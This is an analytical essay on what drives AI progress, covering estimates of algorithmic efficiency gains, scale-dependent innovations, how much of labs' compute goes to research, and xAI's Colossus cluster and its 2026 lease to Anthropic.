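The largest change in design was the Transformer, the type of neural network that replaced older language models in 2017–2018. Later changes have been much smaller. In small experiments described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, three well-known improvements together had the same effect as using about 3.5 times as much compute. Switching from Kaplan's advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data to Chinchilla's reduced the compute needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of 2024's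 leading models.

Byrnes (2026) gives the most detailed skeptical account, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He accepts that the Transformer was very important, but estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have raised compute efficiency by less than 10× in total, or about 30% a year. He attributes 2× or 3× of that to mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token, and less than 1.5× to five other changes to the network and its training combined.

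Byrnes also suspects that some larger estimates count the same gain twice. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that algorithmic progress was about 4× a year, which would compound to about 16,000× over seven years. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips and finds that the larger cluster reaches only 40%. If its engineers get it back to 60%, they may record a gain of 1.5×. Multiplying that gain by the growth in the number of chips would count it twice, because the engineers only made the new chips as useful as the old ones. Such gains are also limited, because no company can use more than 100% of its chips' peak speed.

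Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small language model that Andrej Karpathy built to match GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

Without the hardware, the gain is 100× in seven years, or slightly less than 2× a year. Byrnes chose these factors to see whether his account could explain the total, so they aren't measurements. He also says he has never trained a language model. The comparison is still useful, because nanochat's total cost is known and its gain is much smaller than 10× a year would imply. But a small model may be a poor guide to large ones, since some improvements help more at larger scales.

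Data is the largest factor in Byrnes's breakdown. GPT-2 learned from web pages linked from Reddit, whereas nanochat learned from carefully filtered educational text. Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that data has also been the largest factor across the field, as developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and AI-written text aimed at the skills they want. He sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, especially in reinforcement learning (RL), but he gives data part of the credit there too, because RL works only if the model can already solve some of the problems.

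Training models to reason has produced the biggest recent gain in efficiency. Epoch AI attributes a tenfold reduction in compute to it, based on tests of science and mathematics. Byrnes leaves reasoning out of his efficiency total because he regards it as a new ability, so his 30% a year and Anson Ho's 10× conflict less than they seem to. But gains from reasoning belong in any estimate of how soon AI will reach a given capability.

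Data complicates the brute-force argument. A developer can't get good data simply by buying more chips, but it can use chips to filter text, generate new examples and run a strong model to help train a new one. Estimates that include only the compute for the final training run count the gains from this work as software progress.

### DeepSeek's cheap models

In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 became the most famous example of doing more with less. Epoch AI recalculates the ECI as new results arrive, so the scores here, from September 2026, differ by a few tenths from the earlier ones:

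| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's underlying model further in reasoning. The score rose by 6.6 points in less than a month, with the same pre-training. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, this gain was equivalent to about five times the compute, in the same range as the tenfold saving on science and mathematics tests.

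R1 also scored higher than GPT-4.5, though it was released a month earlier by a company with far less compute. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a forum post, estimates that pre-training for R1's May 2025 version took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, between 100 and 200 times less than GPT-4.5. The ratio would be only about 20 if the lowest of Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 is right.

DeepSeek made headlines by putting the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, based on an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. It said this figure left out its earlier research and its experiments with designs and data. The figure also excludes the later work that turned V3 into R1, and the training of any other company's models whose outputs DeepSeek may have learned from. It can fairly be compared with the cost of another company's final training run, such as the estimated $490 million for Grok 4. Comparing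 it with OpenAI's whole research budget, as some people did, makes DeepSeek look cheaper than it was.

Even with those omissions included, R1 is a strong example of catching up cheaply, but o1 was already three points ahead when R1 came out.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's models show a similar gain without the complication of one company copying another. Each earlier generation of GPT took about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. According to the news site Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. But OpenAI used less compute than it had for GPT-4.5, because better post-training brought larger gains for the money.

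*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, uses eight Llama 3 models to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, scored about as well as that trend predicts or better, so it was not a failure of scaling.

GPT-5 scored about 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. By the same conversion, OpenAI would have needed more than 20 times GPT-4.5's compute to improve that much through scale alone. Since GPT-5 apparently used about a sixth as much compute as GPT-4.5, its methods were more than 100 times as efficient by this measure. That is far more than anyone could have achieved in the five months between releases. OpenAI had been developing reasoning models since at least 2024, and GPT-5 brought the accumulated gains to its main product all at once. A one-off gain like this can make a short-term trend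 look much faster than it is.

The low compute of GPT-5 was probably temporary too. Epoch AI reports an estimate that compute for reasoning training can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of the total to as much as pre-training in eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 is now out, but outsiders can't easily check the prediction without published figures.

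### The speed-up of 2024

AI progress became almost twice as fast in 2024. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the best Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score at each date from late 2021 to the end of 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 (90% interval 6 to 11) and by 15.5 points a year afterward (13 to 18). The change could have come as early as March 2023 or as late as August 2024.

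Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a clear speed-up in three of four measures of progress: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. A separate, faster trend for reasoning models best explained the speed-up. The fourth measure, which used unusual machine-learning problems and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. The other three consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where RL works well because a computer can check the answers. Progress in other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

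Some people doubt that the change is real. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on measuring AI, points out that the ECI and the time horizon could share the same measurement error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on artificial data that contained none, it falsely detected one 38% of the time.

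The newer data makes an error less likely. In September 2026, Epoch AI put progress since the first reasoning models at 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Its line, fitted to models released up to June, predicted a best score of about 166 for mid-September, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* had predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large share of compute. The ECI showed no sign of a slowdown by September.

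Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year both before and after 2024. It grew more slowly for the models with the best scores, since most of those released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or growth of less than 1.6× a year. Growth in the supply of new chips has slowed. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since.

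These figures allow a rough check on the rate of software progress. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 9 points, a gain of 15.5 points a year corresponds to effective compute growing about 50-fold a year. Better methods supplied a factor of about 10 if training compute grew fivefold, or about 30 if it grew only 1.6-fold. Both estimates are within Anson Ho's range, but all growth that didn't come from training compute is counted as software progress, including some that came from the extra inference compute that reasoning models use.

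## Does progress in algorithms itself need compute?

Much algorithmic progress does need compute, for two reasons. Some improvements save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a developer has to train at large scale to get the full benefit. Finding and testing improvements also takes compute, and leading developers spend several times as much compute on research as on the final training runs of the models they release. But many important ideas began in very small experiments.

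*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists training compute and experiment compute as separate bottlenecks. A shortage of training compute limits what developers can gain from methods they already know, and they discover new methods more slowly when they lack compute for experiments.

### Improvements that work better at scale

Researchers usually describe an improvement by a single compute-equivalent gain, such as 3×. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, let the gain vary with the size of the training run:

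compute needed with the new method = C ÷ f(C)

C is the compute the old method needs to reach some level of performance, and f(C) is the gain from the new method. If f(C) is 3 at every scale, the improvement helps a university and OpenAI equally. If f(C) rises with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and the developers with the most compute benefit most.

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team wanted to explain this gain. If the estimate is right, it should be possible to name the inventions responsible and measure what each one contributed.

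They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. In a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they swapped one component at a time for an alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A newer way of encoding the positions of words gave a 1.44× gain. Changing the rule that adjusts the parameters during training gave 1.67×, and moving the step that keeps numbers within a stable range gave 1.87×. Different schedules for shrinking the adjustments over time differed by less than 5%.

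The combined gain was smaller than the separate estimates imply. Multiplying those estimates suggests that a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main type of language model before the Transformer, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Replacing one part at a time can exaggerate how much each part matters. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform even worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

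The total gain at this scale was about 76×, even with generous allowances for three improvements the experiments did not cover (better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs). That is nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000×.

### LSTMs against Transformers

Scale-dependent innovations could fill most of the gap. To look for them, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. In these experiments, ten times the compute removed about 19% of a Transformer's reducible loss but only 14% of an LSTM's. (Both figures are lower than the Chinchilla formula's 30%, which comes from different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens.)

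The Transformer improves faster with compute than the LSTM does, so its advantage keeps growing. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4, according to the fitted curves.

The team also trained a "retro" Transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017. It improved with scale almost as quickly as the modern version, so those four changes seem to help by about the same factor at every size.

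Switching from Kaplan's scaling advice to Chinchilla's also matters more at larger scales. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the gain from switching is only about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP but 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. This helps explain why nobody corrected the advice until 2022. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs.

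Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the study uses as the 2023 level for notable models, gives this breakdown:

| Change | Gain over an LSTM | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, using Kaplan's advice | 352× | yes |
| Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | yes |
| Mixture-of-experts and smaller changes | 2.6× | assumed not to |
| All together | 3,360× | |

The gains multiply, so the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. On that basis, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. Better data and many small inventions could plausibly explain the remaining 6.5× gap with the estimate of 22,000×.

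For a developer limited to about 10^16 FLOP, the same algorithmic changes might have brought a gain of only 20× in a decade. Hardware improved by about 32× over ten years if it followed Moore's law. A small developer and a large one can therefore use the same published methods and make algorithmic progress at very different rates.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The main weakness of this work is that its models are small. The largest runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, are extrapolations by a factor of about 100,000. Even that larger amount is less than a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. The team ran its final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an older type of Nvidia chip.

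Small errors in the slopes of the curves produce large errors in the estimated gain over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the gain with the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes 25% larger or smaller than they measured. If the curves keep their measured values at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485× to 35,860×. A looser test, which also changes the curves in the range where the team had data, gives 17× to 2.16 million×. The first range is more sensible but still very wide. The two scale-dependent changes provide most of the gain in all these cases, so that conclusion is safer than the total of 3,360×.

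The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. However, the result has some independent support. The Transformer's extrapolated advantage at 2017 levels of compute is about 77×, not far from the 60× that Ho and colleagues had estimated by a different method.

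Evidence about newer techniques is mixed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of mixture-of-experts designs. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP, and the other 20× at 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a constant 2×, so they may have underestimated the role of scale. Reinforcement learning (RL) on reasoning problems probably depends on scale too, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes. Nobody has measured this dependence as cleanly as the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs.

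### Why the measured rate depends on the starting point

Scale-dependent innovations make it hard to measure how fast algorithms are improving. In an example from Byrnes, nobody changes the Transformer after 2018, but its advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025 because developers train larger models. A researcher who compares each year's best model with an LSTM would report that algorithms became ten times more efficient over those seven years, or nearly 40% a year.

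Gundlach and colleagues calculate a similar case, a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but relative to ordinary Transformers it is always 2×, so it doesn't rise at all.

Both figures are correct, but a forecaster could easily misinterpret the first. The 63% a year comes from growth in compute and would disappear if training runs stopped growing. Transformers still benefit from compute only as much as their own scaling law predicts, with ten times the compute removing the same 19% of the reducible loss. That improvement is equivalent to 10 times the compute when measured in Transformer compute, or about 24 times when measured in LSTM compute.

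Some of the gains counted as better methods in the yearly estimates of software progress may therefore have come from larger training runs. This applies most to the threefold yearly gain in the 2024 study, which covers the period when Transformers replaced LSTMs. Larger runs are a much weaker explanation for recent progress. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that models improved a great deal in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

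### How much compute goes to research

Progress in algorithms also depends on compute because researchers need it to test ideas, and small tests can be misleading. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." An idea can also fail in a small test and succeed in a large one. Training GPT-2 to reason with RL would probably have been a waste of time, but the same approach worked very well on models of GPT-4's size.

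OpenAI's spending in 2024 gives the best view of what this costs. Epoch AI used press reports, based on documents for investors, that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. The documents also listed $1 billion for research compute, but this was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, for a full amount of $2 billion. That brings the total for training and research to $5 billion.

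To find out how much of this went into final training runs, Epoch AI estimated the cost of every model that OpenAI released or announced from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives a cost of about $400 million. All the final runs together cost about $500 million.

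The remaining $4.5 billion paid for experiments, basic research, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. Not all of this was a search for better algorithms. The documents also included projections for the last quarter of the year. The two-year assumption has little effect, though. Final runs would have made up about 12% of the total if OpenAI had spread the research cost over one year, and about 8% over three years.

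Two Chinese companies have since published comparable figures. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared them with OpenAI:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

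A company that is catching up should need fewer experiments, and MiniMax fits this pattern. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai fits less well, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The table also measures dollars rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during research, while people fix errors and wait between runs, so research accounts for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

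For research, a company's total compute matters more than the size of its largest cluster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) ranks SpaceXAI last among five leading developers at the end of 2025, with 615,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.74 million and used roughly half of its compute that year for research and training. If the same split applied in December, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training, more than SpaceXAI's total. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic also spent more on compute for research and training in 2025 ($4.1 billion) than on inference ($2.7 billion).

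### The ideas production function

Heavy spending on experiments shows that companies think they need the compute. It doesn't show how much slower progress would be without it. Economists approach such questions with an ideas production function, a formula for how research inputs turn into better technology. Whitfill and colleagues use this version in their work on time horizons:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

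A is the efficiency of the methods, and the left side, dA/dt, is how fast it improves. E is experiment compute, and λ determines how much it helps. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times the experiment compute to double the speed of research. The exponent β (unrelated to the β in the Chinchilla formula) describes how much harder new ideas are to find after researchers have used the easy ones.

If experiment compute stops growing, progress continues but slows. If β is 1, A rises by the same amount each year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

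If experiment compute keeps growing at a steady rate, the two effects eventually balance. Ideas get harder to find just as fast as the extra compute makes up for it, and the formula settles into a simple rule:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

By the estimates given earlier, algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year while OpenAI's research and training compute grew 3.3-fold. These rates are about equal, so λ ÷ β is about 1. If compute growth slowed to 1.8-fold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress would slow to about 1.9-fold a year. Effective compute would grow 3.4-fold a year instead of 11.5-fold, and time horizons would also grow half as fast.

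The same rule limits what a single large purchase of chips can do. If experiment compute suddenly becomes ten times larger than expected and then grows at its old rate, research speeds up for a while, until methods are roughly ten times as efficient as they would have been. After that, they improve no faster than before. This reasoning applies better to the whole field than to one company, because companies also benefit from each other's discoveries.

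The weak point is that experiment compute is the only input in the formula. Whitfill and colleagues assume this for simplicity, and an assumption that only compute drives research can't also be evidence for it. In an appendix, they add the number of researchers, L:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × [(1 − s) × growth rate of E + s × growth rate of L]

Here s is the share of the research input that comes from people. If staff and compute grow at the same rate, s has no effect and the original formula works just as well. If compute growth slows while companies keep hiring at the old rate, the original formula predicts too large a slowdown. It is hard to tell from the historical trend which version is right, because AI companies were buying chips and hiring people at the same time.

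### Can researchers replace compute?

The version with researchers still assumes that people and chips can replace each other to a particular, moderate degree. A good researcher might save a lot of compute by designing better experiments or recognizing a bad idea before testing it. Or researchers might come up with far more ideas than the company has chips to test, so hiring more of them would achieve little.

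Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is closer to the truth by studying how companies respond to prices. They estimated this relationship:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily people and compute can replace each other. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company uses about σ% more compute per employee. When σ is above 1, the two can largely replace each other. Below 1, adding one does little without more of the other, and at 0 it achieves nothing.

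Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they estimated σ at 2.58, which suggests easy substitution. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of its leading models that each company had enough compute to run, the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean no substitution at all.

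The estimates disagree because the price of compute and the price of a large experiment moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A given amount of computation became much cheaper, and companies shifted their spending from staff toward compute, as they would if chips were a good substitute for people. But leading models grew faster than computation got cheaper, so the cost of an experiment nearly as large as those models rose faster than wages. Companies still shifted their spending toward experiments, which suggests that they had no good substitute for large experiments.

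There are good arguments for the second approach. Paino's remark suggests that small experiments are often a poor substitute for large ones. And accounting for the size of the leading models completely changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

However, the data is too weak to settle the matter. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio comes from how OpenAI labeled its spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on its other research and development as on final training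 runs that year.

### Inventions that needed little compute

The strongest evidence against a compute bottleneck in algorithms research is that many successful innovations took very little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) lists 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s.

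Training all the models in the original Transformer paper took only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. In June 2026, Colossus 2 could have done that much calculation in about a tenth of a second at the 40% utilization assumed earlier.

Barnett counts only experiments that appear in the papers, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests on larger models that may use most of the compute. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind will use about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s in 2028. That would be too much for most universities but less than 0.1% of the present capacity of Colossus 2.

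Barnett concludes that strict limits on compute would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute could slow it substantially. They disagree less than it seems, because Barnett counts inventions and Gundlach's team measures the gains from using them. Researchers limited to GPT-2's compute could still have invented the Transformer, but they could not have used it in larger training runs, where it saves the most compute.

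Better data may be another way around the bottleneck, since cleaner text can help even a very small model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models with every combination of a typical training recipe and a typical public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. With up to 10^19 FLOP per model, the improvement in data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and the improvement in recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times. The gains were mostly independent, so developers didn't need the latest recipe to benefit from better data.

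Patel and Han warn against applying this directly to leading models. A small model has little room for useless information, so careful filtering helps it a lot. A large model can absorb much more text, including poor text, and may lose more from a smaller dataset than it gains from a cleaner one. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but eventually became harmful as compute increased. Patel and Han also think many changes to training recipes mattered less for saving compute than for making very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory. Experiments with small models can't measure that benefit. Patel and Han's datasets also contain mostly ordinary web text, whereas developers now use part of their research compute to generate new data.

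DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that innovated with fewer chips. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* singles out one of its inventions, multi-head latent attention, as a real change in model design. It reduces the memory a model needs to process long texts, with little loss in quality. A shortage of chips may encourage such work, because it gives researchers a reason to look for more efficient methods and to stop unpromising experiments early.

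But of the 17 innovations in V3 that Barnett lists, DeepSeek developed five and took the other 12 from elsewhere. The true share from outside may be higher, since companies tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that one company can make progress with relatively few chips while others publish their results. It is much weaker evidence of how fast the whole field would advance if every company had as few.

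## Does one giant cluster add to the world's compute, and can growth last?

Colossus holds about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity, and most of that 4% would probably exist elsewhere if Colossus had not been built. Advanced chips have been scarce for most of the time since xAI began building, so other buyers would have taken most of the cluster's chips. The world's total capacity is growing about 2.6-fold a year. The leading developers' compute is growing faster because they are taking a larger share of the total, but they can keep increasing their share for only a few more years.

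### When a purchase adds compute

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough for those calculations. A process called advanced packaging joins the two. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, and then memory was. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's supply of both advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies.

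When suppliers already sell everything they can make, another order only changes who gets that year's chips. xAI doubled Colossus 1 to 200,000 chips during the packaging shortage and filled Colossus 2 during the memory shortage, so nearly all of those chips would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

A buyer can add to the world's compute by paying for new production. Some large customers have reportedly offered to fund new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix, including the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Ordinary orders also add capacity, but more slowly, because suppliers expand when they expect demand to last. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that does this packaging, could process 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. xAI's orders helped justify that expansion, but they were a small part of the demand.

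AI companies can also increase the world's AI compute without increasing chip production, by outbidding other industries. Most advanced logic dies still go into phones, computers and network equipment, so AI chip designers can get more of them by paying more. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects AI companies to outbid phone makers for memory too. He forecasts that higher memory prices could cut yearly smartphone sales from 1.4 billion to 800 million or fewer, according to Longport.

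A company can also add compute by getting its chips running sooner. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were running, assuming installation takes three months.

xAI's gas turbines helped it here. According to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, Colossus 1 got its first large grid connection, of 150 MW, in May 2025. That would have covered most of what the first 100,000 chips needed, but those chips had already been running for eight months. The gain for the world was probably smaller, since another buyer might have had a building with power ready. And if a chip lasts five years, even an eight-month head start adds only about 13% to its working life.

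Colossus's effect on advanced AI also depends on who would otherwise have used its chips. By Epoch AI's central estimates, five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 38% of the 16 million running. The rest did other work, such as choosing what people see on social media or running models from smaller companies. If xAI took its chips from other users in proportion to their shares, nearly two-thirds came from outside the leading laboratories. Colossus could therefore have increased the compute available for the most advanced AI even if it added almost nothing to the world's total.

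### Colossus's share of the world total

At the end of 2025, the two Colossus sites had about 554,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.5% of the world's running AI compute. By late November 2026, they had about 1.75 million. Epoch AI has not published a world total for that date, but its *Data Insights* puts growth in the world's computing capacity at 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, about 38 million H100-equivalents would have been running worldwide by late November, and 48 million would have been sold. Colossus's share would have been 4.6% of those running or 3.6% of those sold.

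These figures are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* infers most sales from companies' revenue and estimated prices, and its 90% intervals typically run from about a third below the central estimate to half above it. But no plausible error would make Colossus a large part of the total. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped enough of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone to equal 2 million H100s, more than both Colossus sites have together.

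Even if every chip in Memphis had added to the world's computing power, the total would be only two or three weeks ahead of where it would have been without them.

### The Anthropic lease

In May 2026, SpaceX began renting Colossus to Anthropic, one of its main competitors in AI. Anthropic needed the chips because demand for its Claude models had grown much faster than planned. The company had prepared for tenfold yearly growth, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), but chief executive Dario Amodei said revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter.

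Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced the agreement on May 6. Within the month, Anthropic would get all of Colossus 1's capacity, which it put at more than 300 MW and 220,000 Nvidia chips. The same day, it doubled paying customers' five-hour usage limits for its programming tool, Claude Code. The announcement didn't mention Colossus 2, but Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said the company would add chips there throughout June, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

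SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in its S-1. According to the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while capacity was increasing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total in its title, but Anthropic will pay that much only if the agreement runs to the end. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice. According to Measured AI, that right begins after the first three months.

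According to a revised version of the filing, quoted by robonomics in *SpaceX*, the full lease covers about 325,000 chips across the two sites. Colossus 1 has about 230,000, so roughly 95,000 must be newer Blackwell chips at Colossus 2. All the leased chips together amount to about 510,000 H100-equivalents, or 43% of what Anthropic used from all its suppliers at the end of 2025. The price works out to about $3.30 per H100-equivalent per hour, above the $1.50 to $3 that Epoch AI assumed OpenAI had paid to train GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium, and reports that rental prices across the market rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May.

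Other customers followed, according to Measured AI:

| Customer | Chips | Price per month | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 325,000 | $1.25 billion | May 2026 to May 2029 |
| Google | about 110,000 | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 |
| Reflection AI | not public | $150 million | July 2026 to the end of 2029 |

Google agreed to pay more than twice as much per chip as Anthropic did. If all of Google's chips are Blackwells, it would still pay about 40% more for the same computing capacity.

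### When a rival uses the cluster

SpaceX described the Anthropic deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". Measured AI sees it partly as an admission that Grok had underperformed, since a developer that needed all those chips for its own models would have few left to rent out. Both explanations can be true. SpaceXAI was moving its training to Colossus 2, and its own supply of compute kept growing. If Google's chips are Blackwells at Colossus 2, the company would have had about 970,000 H100-equivalents left in late November after the Anthropic and Google leases, compared with the 615,000 it used at the end of 2025. Reflection and other customers use some of what is left.

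The lease shows that owning a cluster guarantees little. xAI had exclusive use of Colossus 1 for about 20 months before the chips were leased to Anthropic, a competitor that could earn more from them. Most of Anthropic's capacity in Memphis serves Claude subscribers, but that could still help the company build better models. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so moving some customers to Colossus frees other chips for research.

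The lease changes much less for the whole field, because the same chips are running. Anthropic would probably have rented many of them from another cloud company if xAI had never bought them. The lease might speed up progress if Anthropic uses the chips better than SpaceXAI would have. But someone who argues that xAI would win by owning the most chips can't count the chips Anthropic is using toward xAI's total.

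The rent could also pay for expansion. At the full rate, Anthropic pays $15 billion a year, more than the $12.7 billion that SpaceX's AI business invested in 2025. Whether a larger Colossus would add to the world's compute depends on the same shortages.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI links the sixfold growth in new computing power in 2023 to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Nvidia's then-new H100 chip. The more recent growth of 2.5-fold a year may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between products, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next chip, Rubin, by the end of July.

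The leading developers are growing faster than the market. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Chips have provided about 30% more compute per dollar each year, so tripling the budget buys nearly four times the compute.

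A commentary in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world's chips can process is growing three- to fourfold. The two rates are hard to compare directly, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) also concludes that record spending isn't buying enough compute to meet demand.

### Why training runs can outgrow the chip supply

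The fivefold yearly growth in training compute for leading models is twice as fast as the recent growth in chip sales. This is possible because one training run uses only a small part of the world's chips:

training compute = world capacity × developer's share × share of its chips in the run × utilization × time

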